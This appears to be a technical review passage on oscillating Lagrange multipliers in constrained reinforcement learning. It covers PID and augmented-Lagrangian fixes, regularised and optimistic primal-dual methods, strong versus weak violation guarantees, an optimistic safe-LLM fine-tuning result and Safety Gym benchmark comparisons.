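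One crude remedy is to reset λ to zero as soon as the policy satisfies the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues object that a developer sees only a noisy estimate of the cost. If the best policy lies exactly on the limit, a batch with an unusually low estimate can make it appear well within the limit, and the reset then removes a penalty that the policy still needs.

In the toy problem, a faster λ makes violations smaller. If λ moves α times as fast, the solution becomes θ = 1 + sin(√α t)/√α, and the peak cost falls from 2 to 1.5 at α = 4 and to 1.1 at α = 100. In the assistant example, raising the step size from 1 to 3 instead caused the oscillation. The effects differ because the policy in that example settled completely before each update of λ, so the only possible error was a jump that was too big. In the toy problem the policy moves gradually, and a slow λ falls further behind it.

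A faster λ has a drawback, however. In the toy problem, λ still swings between 0 and 2 at every value of α, but more often when it updates faster. In Stooke and colleagues' robot experiments, a faster λ made the cost oscillations smaller and eventually removed them, but the reward fell. At the fastest settings, the weight on cost similarly jumped between its extremes, which left the policy little time at a steady weight to learn the task.

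### Why some problems settle by themselves

The assistant example did settle at a small step size because its helpfulness reward, 12x − x², curves downwards. If harm and the multiplier change continuously, and u is the distance of harm from its limit of 2, the equations combine into u″ + 2u′ + u = 0, where each prime is a rate of change over time. The middle term acts like friction. In the toy problem, reward and cost are both straight lines, so the equation is u″ + u = 0, which has no friction term.

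Platt and Barr analysed the general case in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1987), a paper on neural systems that solve constrained problems. As Stooke and colleagues summarise it, the damping comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. If the system minimises the objective and this sum is positive in every direction, the system converges to a point that satisfies the constraint. Platt and Barr also noted that the system tends to oscillate on the way there, at a frequency that depends on how fast λ is updated.

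Developers cannot count on curvature to damp the oscillation, because the curvature of a neural network's objective can be positive in some directions and negative in others. The repairs below therefore add damping deliberately, as do the regularised and optimistic updates for which researchers have proved convergence.

### Reacting to the present violation

Stooke and colleagues borrowed their remedy from control engineering, which deals with devices such as thermostats and cruise control. An engineer would call the ordinary update of λ *integral control*, since it responds to the accumulated error. The standard industrial controller adds a *proportional* term, which responds to the present error, and a *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the measurement is changing. The three initials give the name PID. Applied to λ, the rule is

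λ = max(0, K_P × present excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The excess is the cost minus the limit, and the three K values are gains the developer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it never slows a decrease.

In the toy problem, a proportional gain of k makes λ equal to the accumulated excess plus ku. The equation for the cost becomes

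u″ + k u′ + u = 0

Any positive k makes the oscillation die out. At k = 2 the system is *critically damped*, meaning it returns as fast as it can without oscillating. From the same starting point as before, the cost peaks at 1.37, then falls back towards 1. A larger k lowers the peak further but slows the return. At k = 10 the peak is about 1.10, and the excess over 1 takes about ten units of time to shrink by a factor of e.

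Even with damping, the cost still exceeds the limit. At k = 2 it stays above the limit for the whole run, by an amount that shrinks toward zero. The accumulated part of λ has to rise from 0 to 1, and it rises only while the cost exceeds the limit, so the total excess over the run is 1 for every positive k. In the assistant example, the excesses of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on likewise add up to 8, the correct λ. A developer can reduce the total only by starting with a larger λ or raising K_I.

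While the cost is rising, a derivative term with gain m changes the toy equation to (1 + m)u″ + k u′ + u = 0, which describes a heavier object on the same spring. The cost approaches the limit more slowly, but the derivative term adds no friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control can also become unstable.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on four Safety Gym tasks, using a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot with twelve joints. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. They varied K_I from 0.0001 to 1 and set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, with four runs per setting. For each run, they added up the amounts by which the average episode cost exceeded the limit during training.

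The ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym tasks tested. With proportional control, the total violation fell in all four tasks whenever K_I was below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and K_P made little difference. On one task with the four-legged robot, proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of measurement noise, while the reward stayed high across a wide range of K_I. On another task, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. These were the best results on the benchmark at the time, but PID's results were more mixed in later comparisons by other groups.

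Noise limits how strong the proportional term can be. If a batch overestimates the cost by 5 and K_P is 1, the error alone raises λ by 5. Achiam, one of the method's inventors, explains in his thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that cost estimates are very noisy even when the policy barely changes. The published code therefore uses a moving average of the excess and compares the present cost with the cost several updates earlier. Both changes bring back a little of the delay the method was meant to remove.

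Sohrabi and colleagues studied a similar controller that also averages the excess. They tested it on problems other than robot control, including training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap. This problem has one constraint per example. They compared the controller with other methods, tuning each one and running it for 5,000 steps. Only their controller converged to the correct multipliers, although every method classified all the training examples correctly. The other methods included optimisers with momentum, which keep moving in the direction of recent steps. Sohrabi and colleagues argue that momentum can worsen the overshoot of λ, although it often speeds up ordinary training. Adam, SafePO's default optimiser for λ, has this kind of momentum.

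### Augmented Lagrangians

An older way to add friction leaves the update of λ alone and changes the objective instead. The *augmented Lagrangian* subtracts a quadratic penalty from the ordinary one:

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) − (ρ/2) (C(π) − d)²

The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In the policy gradient, each extra unit of cost is weighted by λ + ρ(C(π) − d). The first term is the accumulated excess, and the second is a multiple of the present excess, which is proportional control. Achiam gives this derivation, and ρ has the same role as k in the toy problem. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues had listed an extra curvature term as a drawback of the quadratic penalty, but Achiam's derivation implies that PI control contains the same term, inside the proportional part of λ.

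In practice, a PID controller and an augmented objective can still behave differently. The controller sets λ once per batch and holds it fixed while the policy takes many small steps. An augmented objective can update its estimate of the excess cost after every small step, so the penalty weakens as the policy approaches the limit.

Without λ, the quadratic penalty would not enforce the limit at any finite ρ. The toy policy would settle at a cost of 1 + 1/ρ, where the penalty balances the reward. Adding λ makes a moderate ρ sufficient, but training in discrete steps restricts which values of ρ work. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the toy problem converges if ρ is between 0.1 and about 20. If ρ is smaller, the damping is too weak to offset the growth of the oscillations, and if ρ is larger, the policy overshoots the limit by more each time.

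An augmented Lagrangian can also help when there is a duality gap. In the earlier example with a limit of 5, the ordinary loop alternated between policy A (reward 10, cost 10) and policy C (reward 0, cost 0) and never found policy B (reward 3, cost 4). When the cost is allowed to stay below the limit, the standard formula ignores slack beyond λ/ρ, so it does not penalize a policy for being very safe. With ρ = 1 and λ = 1, A scores −7.5, B scores 3.5 and C scores 0.5, so training picks B. λ then falls to 0, and training stays at B because the scores become −2.5 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C.

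### A separate multiplier for every state

Four papers from 2026 propose further fixes. All report tests on simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, and one also reports other tests. None of the tests used a physical robot or a language model.

One of these repairs replaces the limit on average cost with a limit that applies in every state. A single λ can't enforce this limit well, because it penalises an open floor as heavily as the edge of a hazard. A *multiplier network* takes the state as input and outputs a λ for that state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains why these networks oscillate even more than a single λ. Raising λ beside an obstacle also raises it in nearby states that are safe. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous place, the network may also gradually lose the high λ it had learned there.

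The paper's method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty. For each state in a batch, it also calculates the λ that the augmented Lagrangian update would give and trains the multiplier network to output it. Ordinary gradient ascent on the network's weights doesn't produce the same change in λ, because each weight affects λ in many states at once. ALaM raises the penalty coefficient ρ by 1 percent whenever violations remain too large, with ρ capped at 5.

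The paper compares ALaM with seven other methods on eight tasks, with five runs each. A single λ and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control and an earlier augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillation but often ended with a lower reward, while ALaM achieved low cost and high reward. Returning to gradient ascent for the network while keeping the quadratic penalty increased the oscillations, so the new training step also helps damp them. The network also learned to assign risk sensibly, raising λ around obstacles at higher speeds, when a robot needs more room to brake.

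The paper also proves that ALaM converges, but the proof assumes that the reward is concave and the cost convex in the policy. The tunnel example showed that this assumption can fail even in a very simple task. The proof also assumes that the network can represent λ exactly and that each round finds the best policy. The experiments used a limit of 0.1 instead of zero to avoid overcautious behaviour, so the tested policies did not have to avoid every violation. The higher limit may also have made the problem easier to solve, since a limit of zero leaves no slack.

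### Scaling the correction

A quadratic penalty uses the same ρ throughout training, but a small change to a network's weights can alter the cost a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adjusts the penalty to this sensitivity. It estimates how far the weights would have to move to bring the cost back to the limit, which is roughly the excess divided by the length of the cost gradient. For an excess of 2, that distance is 0.5 if the gradient has length 4, and 4 if the gradient has length 0.5. CSPO pushes the policy by a chosen fraction of this distance, in addition to applying the ordinary λ. The push disappears when the policy is within the limit, so the method doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

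Belouadah and colleagues measured how many epochs, or rounds of training, each method needed to get back under the limit after a violation. The table gives the averages for nine tasks, with the number of violations in parentheses.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 (66) | 7.1 (112) | 6.5 (144) | 4.1 (116) |
| PointButton | 3.7 (104) | 5.1 (83) | 5.0 (125) | 5.2 (145) |
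| CarGoal | 4.2 (117) | 7.2 (141) | 6.1 (148) | 4.4 (135) |
| CarButton | 4.5 (116) | 11.8 (214) | 12.3 (108) | 5.0 (142) |
| Ant | 5.2 (123) | 14.0 (122) | 8.9 (135) | 4.6 (139) |
| Humanoid | 4.9 (101) | 9.7 (140) | 6.5 (124) | 4.2 (135) |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 (40) | 26.3 (110) | 9.3 (118) | 3.2 (84) |
| Hopper | 2.3 (13) | 20.7 (83) | 9.5 (114) | 3.0 (129) |
| Swimmer | 4.4 (20) | 8.7 (28) | 12.8 (116) | 5.2 (25) |

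CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID on every task. The plain augmented Lagrangian was faster still on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, which suggests that much of the gain comes from having any quadratic penalty. Faster recovery doesn't always mean fewer violations, since on Ant CSPO recovered almost three times as fast as PPO-Lagrangian but broke the limit just as often. Belouadah and colleagues excluded the first 30 percent of each 500-epoch run when measuring how often violations occur. If the counts cover the remaining 350 epochs, CSPO was over the limit on Ant about a third of the time.

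CSPO's guarantee is also weaker near the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small step reduces any violation above a certain size, but their proof does not cover smaller violations, where the effect of the reward may outweigh the correction. They note that the method depends on a good estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when violations are rare or abrupt.

### Calculating λ afresh each round

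If accumulation causes the lag, a method could simply stop accumulating. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a new λ from each batch of episodes. Doing this with the ordinary Lagrangian would fail, because for a fixed policy the best λ is zero if the cost is under the limit and the largest allowed value if it is over. Their method adds terms that make λ change smoothly. When λ is between its two extremes, it satisfies

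λ = β (average cost + weighted cost − limit)

The weighted cost is a second average that gives more weight to episodes whose reward is high after subtracting the penalty, and β is a constant. If every episode has the same cost, λ starts to rise when that cost reaches half the limit.

On the simulated Ant robot, with a cost limit of 25, the share of training updates above the limit fell from 38.7 percent with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7 percent. On a two-legged walker, it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 percent. The multiplier λ changed about ten times as much per update as with PPO-Lagrangian, so a steady cost does not require a steady λ. Yu and colleagues also tried starting the penalty early, at a fixed point of half the limit. This left 24.8 percent of updates on Ant above the limit, so an earlier start explains only part of the improvement.

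The drawback of structural dual adaptation is that it has no integral term, which Stooke and colleagues kept in their controller because it removes violations that would otherwise persist. Suppose every episode has the same cost, the limit is 25, β is 0.1 as in the experiments, and each unit of cost brings 5 units of reward. The policy then settles where λ = 5, at a cost of 37.5. If each unit of cost brings only 1 unit of reward, the policy settles at 17.5 and leaves part of its allowance unused. Yu and colleagues prove a bound on this error and show that it vanishes if β matches the correct multiplier, which a developer does not know in advance.

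The error did not cause trouble in their main tests. Besides the robots, they used HASARD, a set of first-person visual tasks. Their method was the only one whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. PID control missed it in nine, but never by more than 5 percent. The results for the other methods came from archived runs rather than new runs alongside theirs.

### Guiding individual actions

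λ also drops while the policy is within the limit, which allows the reward to pull the policy back out. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, add a second source of pressure that does not drop. During training, a network predicts the future cost of each action the policy proposes. If the prediction is over the limit, the algorithm tries some small random changes to the action and looks for a nearby one with a lower predicted cost. It then trains the policy towards that action. A second multiplier sets the strength of this guidance. It rises whenever the algorithm finds a safer action and never falls, so the guidance returns at full strength if the policy leaves the safe region again.

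Liu and colleagues tested the finished policies on 500 new episodes per method, which is a more direct check than averaging over the end of training. They used eight simulated-robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. Ordinary Lagrangian training with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, exceeded the limit on four tasks, and the PID version exceeded it on three. With the added guidance, the average cost was between 0 and 14.4 on every task. The reward rose from 1,331 to 2,886 on Ant but fell by roughly a tenth on two navigation tasks.

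These costs are so far below 25 that the method seems to enforce a stricter limit than the developer set. A multiplier that can only rise would have that effect. The loss of reward is clearer on PointGoal1, a navigation task, under a limit of 5. The guided version of soft actor-critic averaged a cost of 1.8 and a reward of 18.7. An ordinary Lagrangian method built on TD3, another common algorithm, earned a higher reward of 22.7 and still met the limit, with a cost of 4.1.

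## Is the final model safe, or only the average over training?

Most convergence proofs for primal-dual training apply to the average of all the policies a run produces, but a developer usually keeps only the last one. In the sine-wave example, the average cost over each cycle exactly equaled the limit, yet a developer who stopped training at the wrong moment would have kept a policy with twice the permitted cost.

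### What the average guarantee covers

The λ update itself gives a bound on the average cost. Each round adds η times the excess cost to λ, and the rule that λ cannot go below zero can only raise it further. If λ starts at zero, then after K rounds

average excess cost ≤ λ / (ηK)

With η = 0.1, 1,000 rounds and a final λ of 10, the average excess is at most 0.1. The bound holds whatever policies training produced, and a longer run tightens it as long as λ stays bounded. But it does not restrict the cost of any single policy.

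*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar standard result that covers the reward. It applies to *no-regret* algorithms, which do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the policy and λ both follow such algorithms, the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches that of a policy with the highest reward possible within the constraints. A developer can reproduce this average behaviour with a mixture of all the training-time policies.

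Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether averaging the networks' weights could replace the mixture. They used a task with two states, where the only rewarded action also counted against the limit, which allowed the agent to choose it at most half the time. When the policy was a lookup table, the average over training converged to the correct behaviour while the policy itself kept oscillating. When the policy was a neural network, the model with averaged weights did not converge.

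A true mixture requires a lot of storage for a large model. A network with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing 1,000 versions takes 14 terabytes. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls storing the whole sequence impractical. A mixture would also send some users to versions of the model that exceed the limit.

### Error cancellation

Suppose the limit is 25 and the policy's expected cost alternates between 30 and 20 from one episode to the next. After 1,000 episodes the net violation is zero, but the policy was unsafe in 500 of them.

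Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this effect "error cancellations". They define two ways to add up the violations of the policies π₁ to π_K, which later papers call weak and strong:

weak violation = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)

strong violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the example, the weak violation is 0 and the strong violation is 2,500. Weak and strong *regret* are the same two measures for reward, and they add up how far each policy's reward falls short of the best feasible policy's. An unsafe policy can earn more than the best feasible one, so its shortfall can be negative and, in weak regret, cancel the shortfall of a cautious policy. Researchers often call the violation totals "regret" too.

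A useful guarantee bounds the total by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so that the average per episode approaches zero. Efroni and colleagues proved strong guarantees, with bounds that grow like √K, for two algorithms that solve a linear program before every episode. They could prove only weak guarantees for two Lagrangian algorithms, and they attribute the difference to the optimisation methods rather than to their proofs. But linear programs are impractical for large problems. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 time steps, the smaller of their two programs has about a million unknowns, and the larger can have about a billion.

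Müller and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on regularised training that a strong guarantee also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. If the strong violation is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For example, ignoring constants, a guarantee of √K allows a total violation of 1,000 over a million episodes, so at most 200 episodes can exceed the limit by 5 or more. They add that no algorithm can avoid every violation in an unknown environment without further assumptions, because it has to try an action to learn that the action is unsafe.

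Even with a strong guarantee, we don't know whether the last episode is one of those 200. A guarantee about the final model requires *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the current policy's reward approaches the best feasible reward and its constraint violation approaches zero.

### A task that no fixed price can solve

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a small monitoring task in which ordinary training never settles on the right policy. A robot moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at R1 and at least a third at R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. If the robot chooses between its two options by flipping a fair coin at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

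These requirements are minimums, so the multipliers reward time spent at R1 and R2. The robot earns 1 point for each step at R0, λ₁ points for each step at R1 and λ₂ points for each step at R2. The table lists the best policy for several pairs of multipliers.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Best policy | Time at R0, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Alternate between R0 and R1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Alternate between R0 and R2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
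| 1.2 | 0.9 | Stay at R1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | Stay at R2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Any policy | Anything |

Equal multipliers below 1 do not help either, because the robot then spends half its time at R0, which leaves at most a quarter for each of the other places.

The task has no duality gap. When both multipliers equal 1, every step earns 1 point wherever the robot is. The Lagrangian also subtracts a third of each multiplier, because the robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two constrained places. The total is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is also the largest share of time the robot can spend at R0 while meeting both constraints. But every policy scores the same at these multipliers, so knowing them does not help the developer find the right policy.

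The paper argues that such ties are probably widespread. An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has a best policy that never randomises, but a constrained problem often needs randomness. If every best feasible policy randomises, at least one deterministic policy must tie with them at the correct λ while either breaking a constraint or earning less reward. Moskovitz and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the correct fixed weights turn a constrained problem into an ordinary one. They note an exception when the limit is close to the highest or lowest achievable value, because one of the scores then dominates.

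In one run of the monitoring task, the algorithm used the best policy for each λ. When λ₁ passed 1, the robot switched from always leaving R1 to always staying there. The robot spent a third of its time in R1 on average over all 1,000 rollouts, but not in any single rollout. A second run used gradient updates instead of the exact best policy. λ₁ passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. λ₁ kept growing during this delay, which made the temporary violations larger.

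### Leaving the multiplier running

The paper's main theorem concerns an agent that always follows the best policy for the current λ and keeps updating λ while it acts. Over unlimited time, the agent's average behaviour meets every requirement with probability one. Its expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B bounds the difference between any step's score and the required average. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores and an unbiased measurement from each rollout. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy at any particular round meets the requirements, so a developer cannot stop the process and rely on the current policy.

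The proposed remedy is to give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after training. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of state and λ, and trains the policy to maximise the Lagrangian for each λ. During use, λ starts at zero and changes every few steps according to the measured scores, so it tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

The paper tested this on a simulated agent in a square area with four regions, where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time. In each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps, the agent met all four requirements.

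This remedy works well when later effort can make up for an earlier shortfall, as with patrol time, but later caution rarely makes up for harm to people. An assistant run like this would answer more boldly after harmless conversations and become more cautious only after it had given someone a harmful answer. The operator would also have to measure how harmful the answers are throughout deployment, and errors in those measurements would change the model's behaviour.

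### Regularised updates

Another approach changes the training problem so that the policy itself converges. *Regularised* methods do this by adding a small reward for randomness in the policy and a small penalty on large multipliers, which give the problem curvature.

The one-number toy problem from the previous section shows the benefit and the drawback. There, the cost θ and the multiplier λ circled around their correct value of 1. Subtracting τθ²/2 from the Lagrangian and adding τλ²/2 changes the equations to

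dθ/dt = 1 − λ − τθ  and  dλ/dt = θ − 1 − τλ

The oscillations now shrink in proportion to e^(−τt), but they settle at a different point. With τ = 0.1, the cost settles at about 1.09, or 9 percent over the limit. With τ = 0.01, it settles 1 percent over, but the oscillations take ten times as long to die out. If both quantities update simultaneously in discrete steps, the step size must also stay below about 2τ. Reducing the final error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps.

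A developer can remove the remaining violation by training against a stricter limit. With τ = 0.1, a training limit of 0.91 makes the cost settle at exactly 1.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved a result of this kind for policies stored in lookup tables. After on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the current policy's reward is within ε of the best feasible reward, and the policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. Halving ε therefore takes about 64 times as many steps. They also showed that a suitably stricter limit brings the final violation to zero.

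Their main proof requires exact values for the expected reward and cost of each policy. An extension covers policies that depend on a fixed list of features, but it requires errors in the estimated values to be on the order of ε⁸. For ε = 0.1, that is about one part in 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, the ordinary primal-dual method ended up violating the constraint, while the regularised method ended within the limit with slightly less than the best reward. PID control also removed the oscillation, but its reward was far lower. Every method used the same step size, so the comparison may be unfair to PID.

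### Learning in an unknown environment

Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints and to an unknown environment that the algorithm has to learn as it goes. With exact values and several constraints, their bound on the number of steps is on the order of 1/ε¹⁰. In an unknown environment, the strong violation over K episodes grows at most like K^0.93. This was the first such guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method, but the bound on the average violation shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times under a √K guarantee.

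The experiments compared the regularised method with the ordinary one on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The reward was designed to conflict with the constraint, because otherwise the constraint is easy to meet and nothing oscillates. The ordinary method kept breaking the constraint for the whole run, while the regularised method's oscillations shrank. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate changed how often it oscillated but not how far.

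The ordinary method still had the better weak regret, so the ranking of the two methods depended on the measure. Müller and colleagues chose the regularised method's settings by experiment, because the settings from their theorem would have shown a benefit only after many more episodes.

Two other methods achieve a strong guarantee of √K, but both require knowing how much slack the constraints allow. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) uses an augmented Lagrangian. Its algorithm begins by repeatedly running a policy the developer already knows to be safe, such as driving a race car slowly in the middle of the track.

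The method in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need a safe starting policy. Its λ is zero when an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps per episode and ρ is the slack. With 100 steps and a slack of 5, λ switches between 0 and 20.2. To handle these jumps, the method trains the policy with an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary can change in every episode.

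### Optimistic updates

Unlike regularisation, an *optimistic* update does not move the solution. It replaces the current gradient gₖ with 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁, which amounts to predicting that the gradient will change again by the same amount. The added term, gₖ − gₖ₋₁, disappears once the gradients stop changing.

In the toy problem, 100 ordinary simultaneous updates with a step size of 0.1 moved the policy and λ 64 percent further from the solution. Optimistic updates of both moved them about 40 percent closer.

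Making only λ optimistic is not enough in this problem. Summed over time, the correction raises λ by η times the current excess, which is proportional control with a gain of only η. Its damping almost exactly offsets the growth caused by the discrete steps, so the policy and λ keep circling the solution at a nearly constant distance. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that optimism on one side alone never converges in some problems.

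Moskovitz and colleagues' method, ReLOAD, uses optimistic updates for both the policy and the Lagrange multipliers. They prove that its last iterate converges when it updates occupancy measures directly in a known environment. Müller and colleagues object that nobody can carry out those updates efficiently. The version for neural networks updates the policy instead, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for it. This version also needs a copy of the previous value network to calculate the current and previous estimates on the same batch of data.

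Ding and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for an optimistic method that updates the policy directly. The number of steps grows like the square of log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about four times as many steps, compared with about a million times as many for their regularised method. But the proof assumes exact values, a starting distribution that includes every state, and best policies that all have the same state-visit frequencies. For ten actions and a discount factor of 0.99, it also requires a step size of at most 0.000000025, whereas their experiment used 0.1.

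The evidence for ReLOAD with neural networks comes from simulated control tasks, with eight runs per setting. In one task, a two-legged walker had to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Ordinary training usually ended with the walker either lying on the ground or walking upright, above the height limit. ReLOAD trained the walker to move forward on its knees. The average over several ordinary runs looked stable because the runs were at different points in their cycles and cancelled out.

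Moskovitz and colleagues tested ReLOAD on five control tasks, which they chose because standard methods oscillate on them. ReLOAD scored higher than ordinary training, PID control and a fixed λ on all five. The score was the reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit, so it does not show how often the final policies kept within the limit. They also found that an existing benchmark used extreme limits, which avoid oscillation. A good result on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method settles under moderate limits.

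### The language-model result

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies optimism to fine-tuning with a safety constraint. The objective also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. In each round, the algorithm first predicts the next policy and multipliers, then uses these predictions to calculate the actual updates.

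If the model can choose any distribution over responses, the last iterate converges to the exact solution, and the bound on its error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores from the reward models, and a reference model that gives every allowed response at least some fixed positive probability. For long responses, this lower bound is extremely small. A response of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.01 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰.

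For a model with trainable weights, Li and colleagues prove only that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The model may settle anywhere in this neighbourhood, so it may still exceed the limit. The neighbourhood's size depends on the minimum probability and on the errors in each policy update. The proof assumes that small changes to the weights cause only limited changes in the log-probabilities, and that some setting of the weights meets every constraint with slack.

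Their smallest example has one prompt and two responses. The constraint allows the more helpful response at most 30 percent of the time, which is how often the reference model already gives it. With a step size of 0.6, the optimistic method converged but the ordinary method did not. The penalty for moving away from the reference model adds some damping, but too little for steps this large. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that ordinary simultaneous updates would converge with steps below about 0.24.

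Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights, using published reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better than the ordinary method on both helpfulness and safety. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes that made the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment does not show whether optimism beats a well-tuned baseline. As they describe it, the experiment used an optimistic step only for λ and standard PPO-style updates for the policy, whereas the algorithm in their proof uses optimistic steps for both.

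### From the theorems to a large network

The table compares the conditions behind the main guarantees.

| Work | Policy in the proof | Expected rewards and costs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | Lookup table, or a fixed list of features | Exact, or with very small errors | Last iterate within ε |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | Lookup table | Exact | Last iterate converges |
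| Moskovitz and colleagues | Occupancy measure | Exact | Last iterate converges |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Lookup table | Learned from episodes | Strong violation of order K^0.93 |
| Stradi and colleagues | Lookup table | Learned from episodes | Strong violation of order √K |
| Li and colleagues | Any distribution over responses | Exact | Last iterate converges |
| Li and colleagues | Trainable weights | Estimated, with bounded errors | Last iterate reaches a neighbourhood |

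Training a large network differs from most of these settings in several ways. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update for one prompt also changes its answers to others. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the cost, and optimism makes each individual update noisier. If the errors in successive batches are independent, the optimistic estimate 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁ has about 2.2 times the standard deviation of gₖ, although part of the extra noise cancels in the next update.

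The theory is starting to cover more realistic training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) reports that another 2026 work proved last-iterate convergence for general parameterised policies trained with noisy gradients. Such results still depend on conditions that a developer of a large model cannot easily check.

### Choosing a checkpoint

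A developer can also save many versions of the model during training and keep one that meets the limit. This works in the sine-wave example because the policy passes through the correct value twice per cycle. It fails in the monitoring task when each update uses the exact best policy, because the robot's policy jumps between extremes and is never the one the developer needs. Saving more versions would not help in that case, but a regularised or optimistic method might.

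The developer also has to test the chosen version again on new data. Suppose 100 saved versions all have a true average cost of 2.05, just over a limit of 2, and each test has a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the 100 results will typically be about 1.97, so the developer would choose a version that appears to meet the limit but does not. Retesting only that version on new conversations would avoid this bias.

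## How often do training runs break the limit, and how much depends on tuning?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots, where researchers can repeat a run with different random seeds and compare the final costs. In these tests, Lagrangian training usually brings the average cost close to the limit, but individual runs often end above it. A badly chosen setting can leave the cost at more than twice the limit.

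### The Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues built the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym from three robots, three jobs and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a point that moves on a plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. The jobs are reaching goals, pressing the right buttons and pushing a box to a target. Depending on the task, the robot must also avoid hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving obstacles. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

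They measured the final reward, how far the final cost exceeded the limit, and the cost rate over all of training. They divided each result by that of PPO trained without a constraint, so a score of 1 for excess cost means the method exceeded the limit by as much as unconstrained PPO did. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three seeds per task. TRPO is an older relative of PPO, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculates a new penalty from scratch at every policy update.

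| Algorithm | Excess over the limit | Cost rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |

On a task where unconstrained PPO has a cost of 125, an excess of 0.026 corresponds to a cost of 27.6, and CPO's 0.593 to about 84. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, which favoured CPO over Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attributed the result to approximation errors in CPO and inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also cautioned that they had tuned each type of algorithm by hand and that better settings might exist.

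Part of the good compliance came from robots that achieved very little, since a robot that barely moves can easily stay within the limit. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. The Point robot gives better evidence, because TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of the unconstrained reward there with an excess of 0.014.

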